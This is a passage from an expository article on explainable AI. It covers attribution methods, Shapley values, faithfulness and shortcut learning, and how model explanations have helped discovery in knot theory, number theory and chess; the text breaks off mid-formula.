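# Explaining machine decisions to discover new knowledge and improve models: the argument, the evidence and the limits

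## What is an explanation of a machine's decision?

Explainable artificial intelligence is the study of methods that help people understand why a trained computer program gives the answers it gives. These methods are needed because in machine learning nobody writes the program's rules. Engineers choose a flexible mathematical function, supply it with examples, and run a procedure that adjusts the function until its outputs match the examples. The result may detect disease on a scan or beat a Go champion even though its makers cannot state the rule it follows. An explanation describes, in terms a person can use, what such a function relies on or computes. Courts and patients want explanations so that someone can justify a decision to them. Scientists and engineers hope to use explanations to learn something from the model or to fix it.

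### Fitting a model and testing it

A model is a function, fitted to data, that turns an input such as an image into a prediction. To build one that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays, engineers collect images together with doctors' diagnoses and choose a neural network, which is a stack of layers of simple arithmetic units. Millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, set how strongly each unit affects those in the next layer. The parameters start out random. The training procedure compares the network's predictions with the diagnoses, calculates which way to change each parameter to reduce the error, changes it slightly, and repeats this over many batches of images.

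The training procedure only reduces the network's error. It does not favour internal parts that match ideas a person would recognise, as Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. (They work at Guide Labs, which builds a rival kind of model, so they have an interest in the point, but it is a fair description of standard training.) Anyone can write down the finished network's whole input-output relation in mathematical terms, as Roscher, Bohn and colleagues (2019) observe in *Explainable Machine Learning for Scientific Insights and Discoveries*. But the effect of any one parameter depends on a great many others, through many layers of non-linear steps, so reading the parameters one by one reveals very little. A second training run is also likely to produce different parameter values.

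A model's predictive reliability is how well its predictions match outcomes on cases outside its training data. To test it, engineers set some examples aside before training and compare the model's predictions on them with the known outcomes. A common score for this held-out test is the AUROC, the chance that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one; guessing gives 0.5. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, stress that such a test records only the match between predictions and outcomes. Two models that make the same predictions get the same result, even if they arrive at them differently.

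### The main kinds of explanation

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) states that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself, and treats any explanation of a complex model as a second, simpler model that approximates it. The approximation always leaves something out, and explanation methods differ mainly in what they keep.

Attribution takes a model and one input and returns a score for how much each part of the input (a pixel, a word, a blood test) contributed to the output. The version that needs the least compute uses the gradient: for each input part *i* it computes |∂f/∂xᵢ|, the rate at which the output *f* changes when that part changes by a tiny amount. Plotted over an image, the scores form a heatmap, or saliency map. Samek, Wiegand and Müller (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, show why such maps must be read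 with care, using a photograph correctly classified as "rooster" in which yellow flowers cover part of the bird. The gradient is large at the flowers because changing those pixels could uncover more rooster and raise the score, even though flowers are not evidence of a rooster. A different method found the evidence the network had used, the red comb and wattle, by passing the output score backwards through the layers and dividing it at each step according to contribution.

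Shapley values are another form of attribution. They come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players. Here the players are the inputs and the payoff is the prediction. An input's Shapley value is the average change in the expected output when that input is revealed, taken over every possible order of revealing the inputs one at a time.

Other methods examine the network's internal activity, meaning the list of numbers that a layer produces in response to an input. A probe is a simple classifier trained on that activity to test whether it contains some piece of information. For example, a researcher might train a probe on the activity for many sentences, each labelled as past tense or not, and measure its accuracy. High accuracy shows that the information is available, but Madsen and colleagues note that a probe can be perfectly accurate even if the network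 ignores that information.

A concept vector is a direction in a model's internal activity that represents one idea. Researchers compute it from examples with and without the idea, and can then use it to measure how strongly a new input expresses the idea. They can also use it for an intervention, which is a deliberate change to one part of a model, or of the world, to see what else changes. If adding the vector to the activity shifts the model's output as expected, that is some evidence that the direction matters to the computation.

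Unlike probes and concept vectors, a sparse autoencoder does not require a researcher to decide in advance which concept to look for. It is a second network, trained without labels on the first network's activity, that learns to rebuild each pattern of that activity from a few of many possible features. For each input, it gives a short list of active features, and a person then has to work out what each feature stands for, usually by looking at the inputs that activate it. Researchers have found features in language models for the Golden Gate Bridge and for emotional states. The rebuilt activity only approximates the original, which *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists among the method's limits.

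A circuit is a set of units and connections that together carry out one recognisable step of a computation. To find one, researchers choose a narrow task, change or switch off components of the network, and see which changes affect the answer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a common order of work in which researchers first locate the components that carry information from input to output, then interpret them. The result is something like a wiring diagram with each part's role written beside it.

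Finding a counterfactual example does not require access to the model's internal workings. The user supplies a case and a preferred outcome, and the method searches for a similar case for which the model produces that outcome. A rejected loan applicant might learn that the model would have accepted the same application with a somewhat higher income.

Finally, a proxy model is a simple, readable model that stands in for a complex one, such as a short decision tree, a list of rules or a formula. Researchers fit it to the complex model's inputs and outputs. LIME, a widely used method, builds a proxy for a single decision by varying the input many times and fitting a linear equation to the model's outputs, giving the most weight to the variations closest to the original input. Researchers can also use a proxy to test an explanation, by building it from only the patterns the explanation names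 and measuring how much of the complex model's performance it recovers.

All of these methods start from a finished model. The alternative is to build a model that is readable by design, such as a points-based scoring sheet. Another example is a concept bottleneck model, which scores the input on concepts that people have defined and then predicts from those scores alone. Madsen and colleagues built a language model, Steerling-8B, in which the score of each candidate word is exactly the sum of contributions from separate concepts plus a remainder that the model reports. Because this sum is part of the computation, it cannot misdescribe the computation, but the concept labels still can. For example, a concept labelled "sports" might also carry information about gender, which the label leaves out.

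### A worked example

*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) uses a model small enough to check by hand. It has two yes-or-no inputs, fever and cough, and gives a risk score of 80 if the patient has both and 0 otherwise. If all four combinations are equally common, the average score is 20. A patient with both symptoms scores 60 points above average, and the task is to divide those 60 points between fever and cough.

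When an input is unknown, the calculation averages over its possible values. The expected score is 20 when neither input is known. When only the fever is known, the cough is present half the time, so the expected score is (80 + 0) / 2 = 40. It is also 40 when only the cough is known, and 80 when both are known.

| Order of revealing | Credit to fever | Credit to cough |
|---|---|---|
| Fever, then cough | 40 − 20 = 20 | 80 − 40 = 40 |
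| Cough, then fever | 80 − 40 = 40 | 40 − 20 = 20 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 30 | 30 |

For *M* inputs the general formula is

φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where *S* runs over all sets of the other inputs and *v(S)* is the expected output when only the inputs in *S* are known. With 20 inputs there are already more than half a million such sets for each input, so practical versions rely on approximations or on shortcuts for particular types of model.

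The two values add up to the 60 points, and the symptoms get equal values because they have the same effect in the model. The values also change sensibly when the model does. If a cough adds 10 points with or without a fever, the average rises to 25 and the patient's score to 90. The 65-point difference divides into 30 for fever and 35 for cough. The even split of the original 60 points also matches intuition. It was the most popular answer when Lundberg and colleagues asked 34 people, not selected for expertise, to divide the points.

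These Shapley values don't show the interaction between the symptoms. Each symptom alone raises the expected score by 20, which accounts for 40 of the 60 points. The other 20 arise only because the symptoms occur together. *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (2021) gives a formula in which a Shapley value is an input's own effect plus half of each interaction between that input and one other (and smaller fractions of larger interactions), which here is 20 + 10 = 30. A different model, which starts at −40 and adds 60 for each symptom, also has an average of 20, a score of 80 for a patient with both symptoms, and Shapley values of 30 and 30. But if "fever" is changed to "no", the original model's score drops to 0 and this model's drops to 20, a difference that can't be predicted from the Shapley values. SHAP interaction values, an extension proposed by Lundberg and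 colleagues, distinguish the two models because they show the shared 20 points separately.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) gives two examples of how Shapley values can mislead. In a model that multiplies independent inputs, each averaging zero, every input gets an equal share of the output, whatever the input's size. If the inputs are 10 and 0.1, the product is 1 and each gets 0.5. A positive Shapley value also doesn't mean that increasing the input would raise the score. In the second example, the score is 2 − (x − 1)² and its average over the population is 0. A person with x = 1 gets a Shapley value of +2 but already has the highest possible score, so any change in x lowers it.

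The averaging step also requires choosing whether to fill in an unknown cough using its frequency among feverish patients or among all patients. The two frequencies are equal in this example because the symptoms are independent, but in most real data they differ, and so do the resulting values. Either way, the values divide up the model's output, and they don't show whether fever has anything to do with the illness.

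### Reliability and faithfulness

Faithfulness is how correctly an explanation describes what the model does. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tests this by whether the explanation helps an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. Madsen and colleagues formalise this with two conditions. First, the change in output that the explanation implies must match the change that an intervention produces, within a set tolerance. Second, the intervention must be of a kind that training covered, because otherwise the test measures how the model reacts to unfamiliar data. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes this agreement in behaviour from a stricter requirement, that the explanation match the model's internal steps. A proxy formula could reproduce every output without meeting that requirement.

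A reliable model can have an unfaithful explanation. Suppose the fever-and-cough model gives the right score for every patient, and someone uses its Shapley values to describe it as "start at 20 and add 30 per symptom". That description gives the correct score of 80 for a patient with both symptoms, but it gives 50 for a patient with only a fever, whom the model correctly scores 0.

The reverse case, a faithful explanation of an unreliable model, comes from a study by DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), which Oh and Jin discuss at length. Networks trained to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays did well on held-out images, but lost about half their performance at new hospitals. Saliency maps highlighted some regions that had nothing to do with disease, including the image edges and the laterality markers, which show the left or right side of the body. The researchers confirmed that the maps were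 correct by swapping the markers of a positive and a negative X-ray, which changed the networks' output much more than swapping randomly chosen patches of equal size. The markers correlated with the diagnosis because the positive and negative images came from different sources. The marker is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the data at hand but not where the model will be used. The image source is a confounder, a hidden factor that makes two things vary together although neither causes the other.

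### Two uses

Samek and colleagues give four reasons to want explanations. Two, verification and compliance with the law, concern whether people can trust or contest a decision. The other two are "improvement of the system", or repair, and "learning from the system", or discovery.

In repair, an explanation helps an engineer find out what is wrong with a model and what to change. An engineer who sees that a network uses laterality markers can mask them, or collect images in which they no longer correlate with the diagnosis. In discovery, people use an explanation to learn from the model. A model fitted to millions of examples may have picked up a pattern that no human has noticed, and an explanation might put it into a form that people can study. A claim about the world that comes from an explanation is a hypothesis until someone has tested it independently.

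## Why should an explanation reveal new facts or show how to repair a model?

A model that predicts well is already useful, so the benefit of explaining it isn't obvious. The philosopher Boge's *Understanding (and) Machine Learning's Black Box Explanation Problems* suggests that an answer must start by separating proximate from ultimate aims. The proximate aim may always be to explain some aspect of the model. In discovery and repair, the ultimate aim is a new fact or a better model, and getting from the explanation to either takes several steps.

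### The argument for discovery

Researchers rarely write this argument out in full. It has four premises:

1. The model predicts outcomes on cases outside its training data, so it has caught some regularity.
2. People do not yet know some of the regularities it has caught.
3. An explanation method can recover those regularities from the model.
4. People can understand what the method recovers, and can test it.

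Good predictions on held-out cases show that the model has learned a regularity, because a lookup table of the training examples would have no answer for a new case. But the regularity may exist only in the data set. The laterality markers on the COVID-19 X-rays predicted the diagnosis only among images from the same sources. The first premise also fails if the training data contain near-copies of the test cases, because the score then overstates what the model can do. *Explain the Black Box for the Sake of Science* (Mengaldo, 2024) goes beyond this premise and assumes that the model has learned something useful about the phenomenon itself and that it is causal. The paper concedes that the patterns may be spurious and lead scientists toward wrong answers. In its two illustrations, a network that classifies heart recordings and one that forecasts extreme weather, the paper assumes for the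 sake of example that the models are causal, which a held-out test can't establish.

The claim that people do not know some of these regularities is plausible when a model was trained on far more data than any person could study. Mengaldo points to weather forecasting and protein folding, where models have sometimes outperformed methods that scientists built from theory, and takes this as a sign that the models found patterns missing from the theory. The claim fails if the model learned only what experts already know, or if its advantage does not come from knowledge.

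An unfaithful explanation cannot recover a regularity that the model has learned. Even a perfect method may fail if the regularity has no short description and every readable summary loses it. An accurate attribution still recovers only part of what the model learned. Mengaldo calls the data that a model treats as important the "machine view" and describes it as a glimpse, because it shows which data the model used but not how it used them. In the fever-and-cough model, for example, learning that both symptoms matter does not reveal that the score stays at 0 unless the patient has both.

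The last premise depends on people. Roscher and colleagues argue that an algorithm usually cannot complete this step alone, because a list of important inputs explains something only once someone who knows the field relates it to a question. They separate an algorithmic explanation, which gives the causes of a model's decision, from a scientific one, which accounts for something in the field of study. The step fails if experts cannot connect the pattern to anything they know, or if nobody can run an experiment on it. It can also fail if an expert too easily finds a story to explain the pattern. Roscher and colleagues cite a 1991 review of psychology experiments in which people who had to explain or imagine a possibility became more confident in it, even when it was false. A radiologist who has to say why a heatmap highlights part of a lung could become overconfident in the same way.

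### What machines know and what people know

Been Kim, a researcher at Google DeepMind, uses two overlapping sets to describe the hope of learning something new from machines. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, which Kim co-wrote, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) use *M* for roughly the knowledge in a machine and *H* for human knowledge. The overlap, *M ∩ H*, is the knowledge both share. Discoveries would come from *M − H*, the knowledge that only the machine has. Schut and colleagues complain that most research stays in the overlap. A probe, for example, can find only a concept that the researcher already had in mind.

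Schut and colleagues hypothesize that *M − H* is not empty. They give three possible sources of superhuman performance: computing power, a new way of reasoning over existing knowledge, and knowledge that people lack. They count only the last two as superhuman knowledge, so superhuman performance does not prove the hypothesis. For example, a pocket calculator beats everyone at long division through computing power alone, and a mathematician can learn nothing from it.

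Surprising behaviour is better evidence, though still weak. Samek and colleagues cite move 37 of the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. The Go expert Fan Hui commented, "It's not a human move. I've never seen a human play this move." It turned out to decide the game. Samek and colleagues add that professionals have "certainly" adopted the program's new strategies since, but offer no evidence for this. Even if professionals have, they could have learned the strategies by studying the moves. During the match it was unclear why the program had played as it did, so the example supports the premise that machines find things people have missed, but not the premise that explanation methods can recover them.

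Schut and colleagues also statistically compared human chess games with those of AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess. They passed 17,184 positions from each through AlphaZero's network and counted the independent directions in the resulting activity. At one late layer, AlphaZero's games gave 8,269 directions and the human games 7,857, about 5% fewer, although the raw positions were almost equally varied (728 against 730). Schut and colleagues treat this as a hint, which seems right because a direction in a network's activity need not be useful, and a record of human games leaves out what players knew but chose not to play.

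A single confirmed case would be much more convincing. Someone would have to take a pattern from a model, establish that experts did not know it, and show that people who learn it do better on new problems without the machine's help. The last condition rules out computing power as the source of the advantage, since a person can't acquire that by studying examples. Schut and colleagues attempted such a test with four chess grandmasters. In a science, an experiment or new observations would replace the new problems. Repeated failure would not show that *M − H* is empty, because the explanation method might be at fault.

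In a Stanford lecture, *Chasing my dreams to communicate with machines*, Kim (2023) added another set, "what we think machines know", which differs from what they do know. The slides list three possible reasons for the gap: the methods rest on wrong assumptions, they do not do what their users expect, or humans cannot understand the result. The first two would invalidate the premise that a method can recover what the model learned, and the third would invalidate the premise that people can understand it. A supposed discovery could therefore belong only to this added set, as a belief about the model that is true of neither the model nor the world.

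### The argument for repair

The case for repair needs only three premises:

1. A test on data from the same source as the training data cannot expose a shortcut.
2. An explanation can expose it.
3. Knowing what is wrong tells engineers what to change.

An example with invented numbers shows why the test fails. Suppose that half the X-rays in a collection show pneumonia, and that a certain marker appears on 90% of those and on 10% of the healthy ones. A network that uses only the marker is right about 90% of the time, both on the training images and on held-out images from the same collection. At a hospital where the marker appears on half of all images whatever the diagnosis, it is right 50% of the time. The held-out score does not reveal this drop, or distinguish this network from one that relies on the lungs and is also right 90% of the time. Samek and colleagues cite several studies that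 found such pairs of models, which had equal scores but relied on largely different features.

This holds only for the overall score. The held-out images include some pneumonia cases without the marker, and the network gets all of them wrong. An engineer who scored those images separately would see the fault, but would have to suspect the marker first. If the marker always matched the diagnosis, there would be no such images to score. Testing the network on data from another hospital would reveal the drop in performance without an explanation of the network's decisions, but it would not identify the cause.

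An explanation exposes a shortcut only if it is faithful, shows the shortcut in a form people can see, and reaches someone who recognises it. Heatmaps often fail the second condition because they show which parts of an image affected the network's output but not what the network detected there. If one hospital's scanner leaves faint noise across the lungs and the network relies on that noise, the heatmap will highlight the lungs and look correct. Kim cites work by her own group suggesting that explanations of finished models may be ineffective at detecting shortcuts nobody already knew about, which are the ones engineers most need to find.

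Diagnosing a fault does not always show how to repair it. Engineers who mask the markers and retrain may find that the new network uses the image edges instead, because the edges reveal the same source. Kim reports that, in language models, finding the layer where a fact appears to be stored gave almost no guidance about which layer to edit to change it.

### How researchers have restated the two arguments

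In their 2017 paper, Samek and colleagues gave the arguments for discovery and repair a paragraph each. On discovery, they wrote that physicists, chemists and biologists want to find the hidden laws of nature more than they want predictions, and concluded that only explainable models are useful to these scientists. That conclusion is too strong because, as Mengaldo accepts, a prediction is often all a scientist needs. On repair, they suggested that a model becomes easier to improve when people better understand what it does and why it sometimes fails, but they did not measure whether this is true.

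A year later, Adadi and Berrada (2018) surveyed the field in *Peeking Inside the Black-Box*. According to Roscher and colleagues, the survey gives four motives for wanting explanations: justification, control and, again, improvement and discovery. Roscher's group then turned to discovery in the natural sciences and added domain knowledge as a requirement.

By 2024 some researchers thought the field had neglected both uses. Biecek and Samek (2024), in *Position*, divide the field into two cultures. BLUE makes explanations for customers and patients and focuses on trust, law and ethics. RED makes them for developers and researchers who want to explore data and debug models. Most of the recent surveys they looked at belonged to BLUE, and they argue that RED needs many more methods. They place both extracting knowledge from good models and fixing bugs in faulty ones in RED, because in both cases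 the user is questioning the model rather than justifying its decisions.

Mengaldo proposes a procedure for discovery. Researchers train a model that matches or beats the best existing methods, extract the machine view, and compare it with the "human view", meaning existing knowledge. Agreement may add confidence in the model, while disagreement gives scientists something to investigate. The machine view must be accurate, reproducible and understandable to experts, and Mengaldo calls these conditions necessary but not sufficient.

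*AI4X Roadmap* (Dale, Kazeev and colleagues, 2025) collects views from a conference on AI in the sciences. In one contribution, Mengaldo makes causality, previously a background assumption, an explicit fourth condition. Mengaldo lists three purposes for explanation in science (confirming knowledge, discovering it and shaping the model's behaviour) and one possible unwanted outcome, false or misleading knowledge. An uninformative explanation only wastes time, but an inaccurate or unstable one can create an illusion of understanding. Mengaldo also says that scientists commonly assume their explanations are correct and reproducible without checking.

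Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, repeat the warning that explanations can be illusory, and extend the argument to engineering design and auditing automated systems. For discovery they favour methods whose output is a short equation. One such method searches a library of candidate terms for the fewest that describe how a system changes over time. An equation supports the premise that people can understand and test the result, because they can derive definite predictions from it, which they can't do with a heatmap. In an engineering example, researchers used Shapley-based scores to find the most important structures in a turbulent flow, then used those structures to guide the training of a flow-control program.

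Mengaldo wrote or co-wrote all three of these recent versions, so they represent one developing position more than independent agreement. Interest extends beyond Mengaldo's work, though. *Interpretability for Discovery* (2026), a workshop on finding novel knowledge in AI models, is due to meet in December at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference.

### A discovery or a fault?

Both arguments start from the observation that the model relies on something unexpected. Suppose the network that classifies heart recordings distinguishes condition A from condition B, and an attribution map highlights a stretch of the heartbeat that cardiologists do not use to tell the two apart. This could have at least four causes.

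| Possible cause | Does altering that stretch change the output? | Does the pattern hold at other clinics? | What the researchers have found |
|---|---|---|---|
| The map misdescribes the network | Little or not at all | Unknown | A fault in the explanation |
| The clinic that sent most of the B cases has a recorder that distorts that stretch | Yes | No | A fault in the model |
| Patients with B often take a drug that changes that stretch | Yes | Yes, where doctors prescribe the drug | A fact about treatment |
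| Condition B itself changes that stretch | Yes | Yes | A new sign of the disease |

The map could look the same in every row. Altering the recording can show whether the map is wrong, but not whether the stretch it marks comes from a distorting recorder or is a new sign of disease, because the network relies on that stretch in both cases. Researchers can use recordings from other clinics to rule out the recorder, but to rule out the drug they would need to compare patients who take it with patients who don't.

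Sometimes the same finding reveals both a fact about the world and a fault in the model. One pneumonia model rated asthmatic patients as low-risk because hospitals had supervised them closely. The rating reflected something true about their care, but it would have been dangerous as a guide to treatment.

Researchers often test explanation methods by asking doctors to outline the tumour on each image, then marking a method down when its map falls outside the outline. Biecek and Samek object that the mismatch may come from the model's behaviour, which is then interesting in itself. If researchers choose methods by how well they agree with experts, they will tend to discard those that reveal a shortcut or a sign the experts have missed.

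Existing knowledge is more often enough to judge what a model relies on when the goal is repair than when it is discovery. We already know that a laterality marker, the "L" or "R" on an X-ray, does not cause pneumonia, so an engineer who finds a network relying on one can immediately call it a fault, then check the repair by measuring performance at a new hospital. Nobody has that kind of knowledge about a new sign of disease. An expert who rejects every sign that looks implausible will discard real discoveries along with shortcuts like the marker, while one who accepts every sign that can be given a plausible mechanism will keep some shortcuts.

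## What have mathematicians and chess players learned from trained models?

Mathematics and chess offer the easiest tests of whether people can learn something new from a model, because anyone can check the result without trusting the explanation that suggested it. If a network gives a mathematician an idea, a proof can confirm it. (AI systems that write proofs themselves are a separate case.) For most chess positions, no one has proved which move is best, but chess programs play so much better than any human that their moves are a good standard. Mathematical data also come from exact calculation, so they contain no hospital markers or errors from faulty recorders that a network could use as shortcuts.

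### A theorem about knots

A mathematical knot is a closed loop in three-dimensional space. Mathematicians tell knots apart using invariants, quantities that stay the same when the loop is bent or stretched. One algebraic invariant is the signature, an integer. For most knots, the space around the loop has exactly one hyperbolic (negatively curved) geometry, and its measurements, such as volume, are geometric invariants. The two kinds of invariant come from very different parts of mathematics, so a link between them is valuable.

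Davies, Veličković and colleagues at DeepMind and the universities of Oxford and Sydney suspected that such a link existed. In *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (2021), they computed invariants for about 2.7 million knots and trained a network to predict the signature from the geometric invariants. On held-out knots, the network predicted the exact signature 78% of the time, against a baseline of 25%, and was never wrong by more than 2. A link therefore probably existed, but the accuracy alone did not show what it was.

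To find out which measurements mattered, Davies and colleagues used gradient attribution. For each input *i* they calculated

rᵢ = (1/|X|) Σ |∂L/∂xᵢ|

which is the size of the gradient, averaged over all the knots in a data set *X*, with the network's error *L* in place of its output. Three inputs had the highest scores, and a new network trained on only those three did as well as the original. The retraining is stronger evidence than the scores, because it doesn't depend on the gradient being a good guide. If three inputs support the same accuracy, they must carry nearly all the information that the original network had extracted.

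All three describe the surface of a tube around the knot. Cut open and laid flat, this surface is a parallelogram. One side, the longitude λ, runs once along the knot, and the other, the meridian μ, runs once around the tube. With the longitude as the horizontal axis, λ is a positive number and μ is a complex number with a horizontal and a vertical part, which makes three measurements. The mathematicians plotted the signature against the horizontal part of μ, coloured each knot by its λ, and saw a pattern that led them to define a new quantity, the natural slope:

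slope(K) = Re(λ/μ) = λ Re(μ) / |μ|²

Here Re means the real, or horizontal, part. The slope measures how far the parallelogram is from a rectangle. Someone who leaves the meridian at right angles and walks along the tube eventually meets the meridian again. Their path equals one longitude minus some number of meridians, and the slope is that number.

The signature is roughly half the slope. *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots* (Davies, Juhász and colleagues, 2021) gives some examples. The stevedore knot has λ = 3.93 and μ = 0.72 + 1.02i, so its slope is 1.83. Half of that is 0.91, and the signature is 0. A more complicated knot has a slope of −18.61, half of which is about −9.3, and a signature of −8. A linear model that used only the slope predicted the signature with 78% accuracy, as well as the whole network did.

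The first conjecture was that, for some constants c₁ and c₂, every hyperbolic knot satisfies

|2σ(K) − slope(K)| < c₁ vol(K) + c₂

where σ is the signature and vol the volume. Several large data sets of ordinary knots supported it. The researchers then constructed about 36,000 special knots by repeating short braid patterns, and found counterexamples. Their later analysis makes clear what goes wrong. If someone takes three parallel strands of a knot and gives them *q* full twists, the slope changes by about −9q and twice the signature by about −8q. The gap between them therefore grows by about 1 with every twist, while the volume stays below a fixed limit.

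The corrected theorem includes another invariant, the injectivity radius inj(K), which is small when the space around the knot contains a very short loop that cannot shrink to a point. Heavy twisting creates such loops. The theorem states that there is a constant *c* such that, for every hyperbolic knot *K*,

|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c vol(K) / inj(K)³

Twice the signature and the natural slope differ by at most a constant *c* times the volume divided by the cube of the injectivity radius. The constant must be at least 0.234, and Davies and colleagues think that 0.3 may be enough. They also proved a version with a correction for short loops that link with the knot an odd number of times, in which the bound depends only on the volume.

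The first conjecture was wrong, but it held in millions of examples because ordinary knots rarely have a very small injectivity radius. A held-out test on ordinary knots would therefore also have missed the mistake. The mathematicians did not use the network in the proof. They built a surface bounded by the knot and calculated the signature from it.

In *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition*, Davis (2021) argues that press reports greatly overstated the role of AI. Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, divides the work into 11 steps and finds that only two used machine learning. Those two established that a relation existed and that three measurements were enough to capture it. People chose the candidate invariants, invented the slope, found the counterexamples and proved the theorem. Davis thinks conventional statistics would probably have worked as well as a network with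 200,000 parameters, because there were only about a dozen inputs, of which three mattered.

This is plausible, though Davis did not try it. A plain correlation might have missed λ, because λ is the same for a knot and its mirror image while their signatures have opposite signs, but standard methods that allow for combinations of inputs could have found it. Davis adds that the work became famous because it involved AI, which gives everyone concerned a reason to exaggerate AI's role.

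Davis accepts that the network contributed more to the other result from Davies's group, which concerns symmetric groups. A symmetric group is the set of all ways to reorder a given number of objects. Mathematicians can associate a pair of reorderings with a polynomial (its Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomial) and with a graph of nodes and arrows (its Bruhat interval) that may have hundreds of thousands of nodes. A 40-year-old conjecture holds that the graph alone determines the polynomial. A network predicted the polynomial's coefficients from the graph with accuracies of 63% to 98%. The accuracies rose to between 95.6% and 99% when the researchers supplied a smaller part of the graph that earlier work had suggested.

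The researchers then used gradients to mark the nodes that most affected the predictions. One type of arrow, the "extremal reflections", was more common between those nodes than in the graphs as a whole, and this recurred when they retrained the network ten times. They had not expected this pattern, and they had never given the network the arrows' types. The pattern led them to a way of splitting each graph into two parts, and they proved that a particular split gives the polynomial through a simple formula. If the formula works for every such split, as their checks on about three million graphs suggest, the old conjecture is true for symmetric groups. This result is better evidence than the knot theorem that attribution can reveal something experts would have missed, although Davis would like to know how many other experiments failed.

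### Murmurations of elliptic curves

In number theory, attribution mostly recovered what mathematicians already knew, but they learned something new from a simpler analysis of the same kind of data. The data described elliptic curves, which are defined by certain cubic equations, such as y² + y = x³ − x. A curve's rank measures how many solutions its equation has in fractions. Rank 0 means finitely many, and a higher rank means a larger infinite set. No known algorithm computes the rank of every curve.

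It is much easier to count solutions modulo a prime *p*, where the two sides of the equation only need to leave the same remainder when divided by *p*. A typical curve has about *p* such solutions, and the discrepancy a_p is *p* minus the actual number. For example, the curve above has 16 solutions modulo 11, so a₁₁ = −5.

Researchers had trained a classifier to predict a curve's rank from a list of these discrepancies. *Murmurations in Short Intervals for Elliptic Curves Ordered by Height* (Kumar, 2026) reports that it worked surprisingly well, which prompted the mathematicians He, Lee, Oliver and Pozdnyakov to ask how rank affects the discrepancies. Among other tools, they used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of the inputs that vary most across a data set. In an example from *Mathematical Data Science* (2025), with 36,000 curves of rank 0, 1 or 2, one such sum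 clearly separates the curves of rank 2 from the others.

He, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Murmurations of Elliptic Curves*, also tried something even simpler. They took a set *S* of curves with the same rank and similar conductors (the conductor is a measure of a curve's complexity) and averaged the discrepancies at each prime:

m(p) = (1/|S|) Σ a_p(E), summed over the curves E in S

The average discrepancy swings above and below zero as *p* increases, and the swings for rank 1 are close to a mirror image of those for rank 0. Number theorists had instead expected curves of higher rank to have more solutions, and therefore lower discrepancies. The plot that revealed this used 4,328 curves of rank 0 and 5,194 of rank 1, with primes up to 1,000. The swings stretch in proportion to the curves' conductors. Experts had studied databases of these curves for years without noticing the pattern,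 which the group called murmurations, after the shifting flocks of starlings.

More sophisticated tools would probably not have led to the discovery. He, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Murmurations*, found that saliency curves and the filters of convolutional networks detect the pattern but mostly yield Mestre–Nagao sums, which number theorists already knew to correlate with rank. An attribution can therefore be accurate and still stay within *M ∩ H*, the knowledge that people and machines share. They credit the discovery mainly to how they represented and averaged the data. Murmurations are thus weak evidence for the value of explaining complex models, and better evidence for asking why a simple one works.

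So far, mathematicians have proved the existence of murmurations only for objects related to elliptic curves or in modified versions. *Variations on murmurations* (Martin, 2025) reports that Zubrilina proved they exist in one large family of modular forms, which are highly symmetric functions. Every elliptic curve corresponds to a modular form, but most modular forms do not come from elliptic curves, so an average over all of them doesn't determine the average over the curves. *Murmurations for elliptic curves ordered by height* (Sawin and Sutherland, 2025) explains that proofs came first for families like this because mathematicians can calculate the averages with trace formulas.

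For elliptic curves themselves, Cowan's *Murmurations and ratios conjectures* (2024) derives a version, but assumes several unproved conjectures. Sawin and Sutherland gave the first result without such assumptions. To do so, they ordered the curves by height, which depends on the size of the equation's coefficients, instead of by conductor. They also replaced the primes with whole numbers that have no small prime factors, and averaged over a broad range of these. Kumar, working under Sawin, has since shown how far mathematicians can narrow the range in a related average over all whole numbers. No one has yet proved the pattern that the four mathematicians first saw, in curves ordered by conductor and averaged at primes.

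*Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), an essay on mathematics and AI, describes a half-joking "Birch Test" for discoveries by AI. The test requires, among other things, that the AI make the discovery without human help. Murmurations fail this condition because people decided what to average. According to the essay, no major conjecture has yet passed the test.

### Searching AlphaZero for new concepts

Researchers first looked in the chess program AlphaZero for ideas people already had, and McGrath and colleagues showed that its network encodes human-like chess concepts. Schut and colleagues point out that this work did not examine the other half of AlphaZero, its search through possible continuations.

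There is some evidence that strong chess networks also move away from human concepts. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a different network with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50% to 65% in deeper layers. They take this to mean that the deeper layers represent chess in an "alien" way. It could also mean that those layers encode the same ideas in a form their methods miss.

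Schut and colleagues set out to find concepts that nobody had labelled. They began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves, because the stronger version must have learned something late in training that changed its choice. For each position, AlphaZero's search gives the line of play it prefers and other lines that it considered and rejected. Schut and colleagues assumed that the preferred line contains more of some concept, and that this concept corresponds to a direction *v* in the network's activity. They then looked for the simplest direction that separates the lines:

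minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ,ⱼ for every step t and every rejected line j

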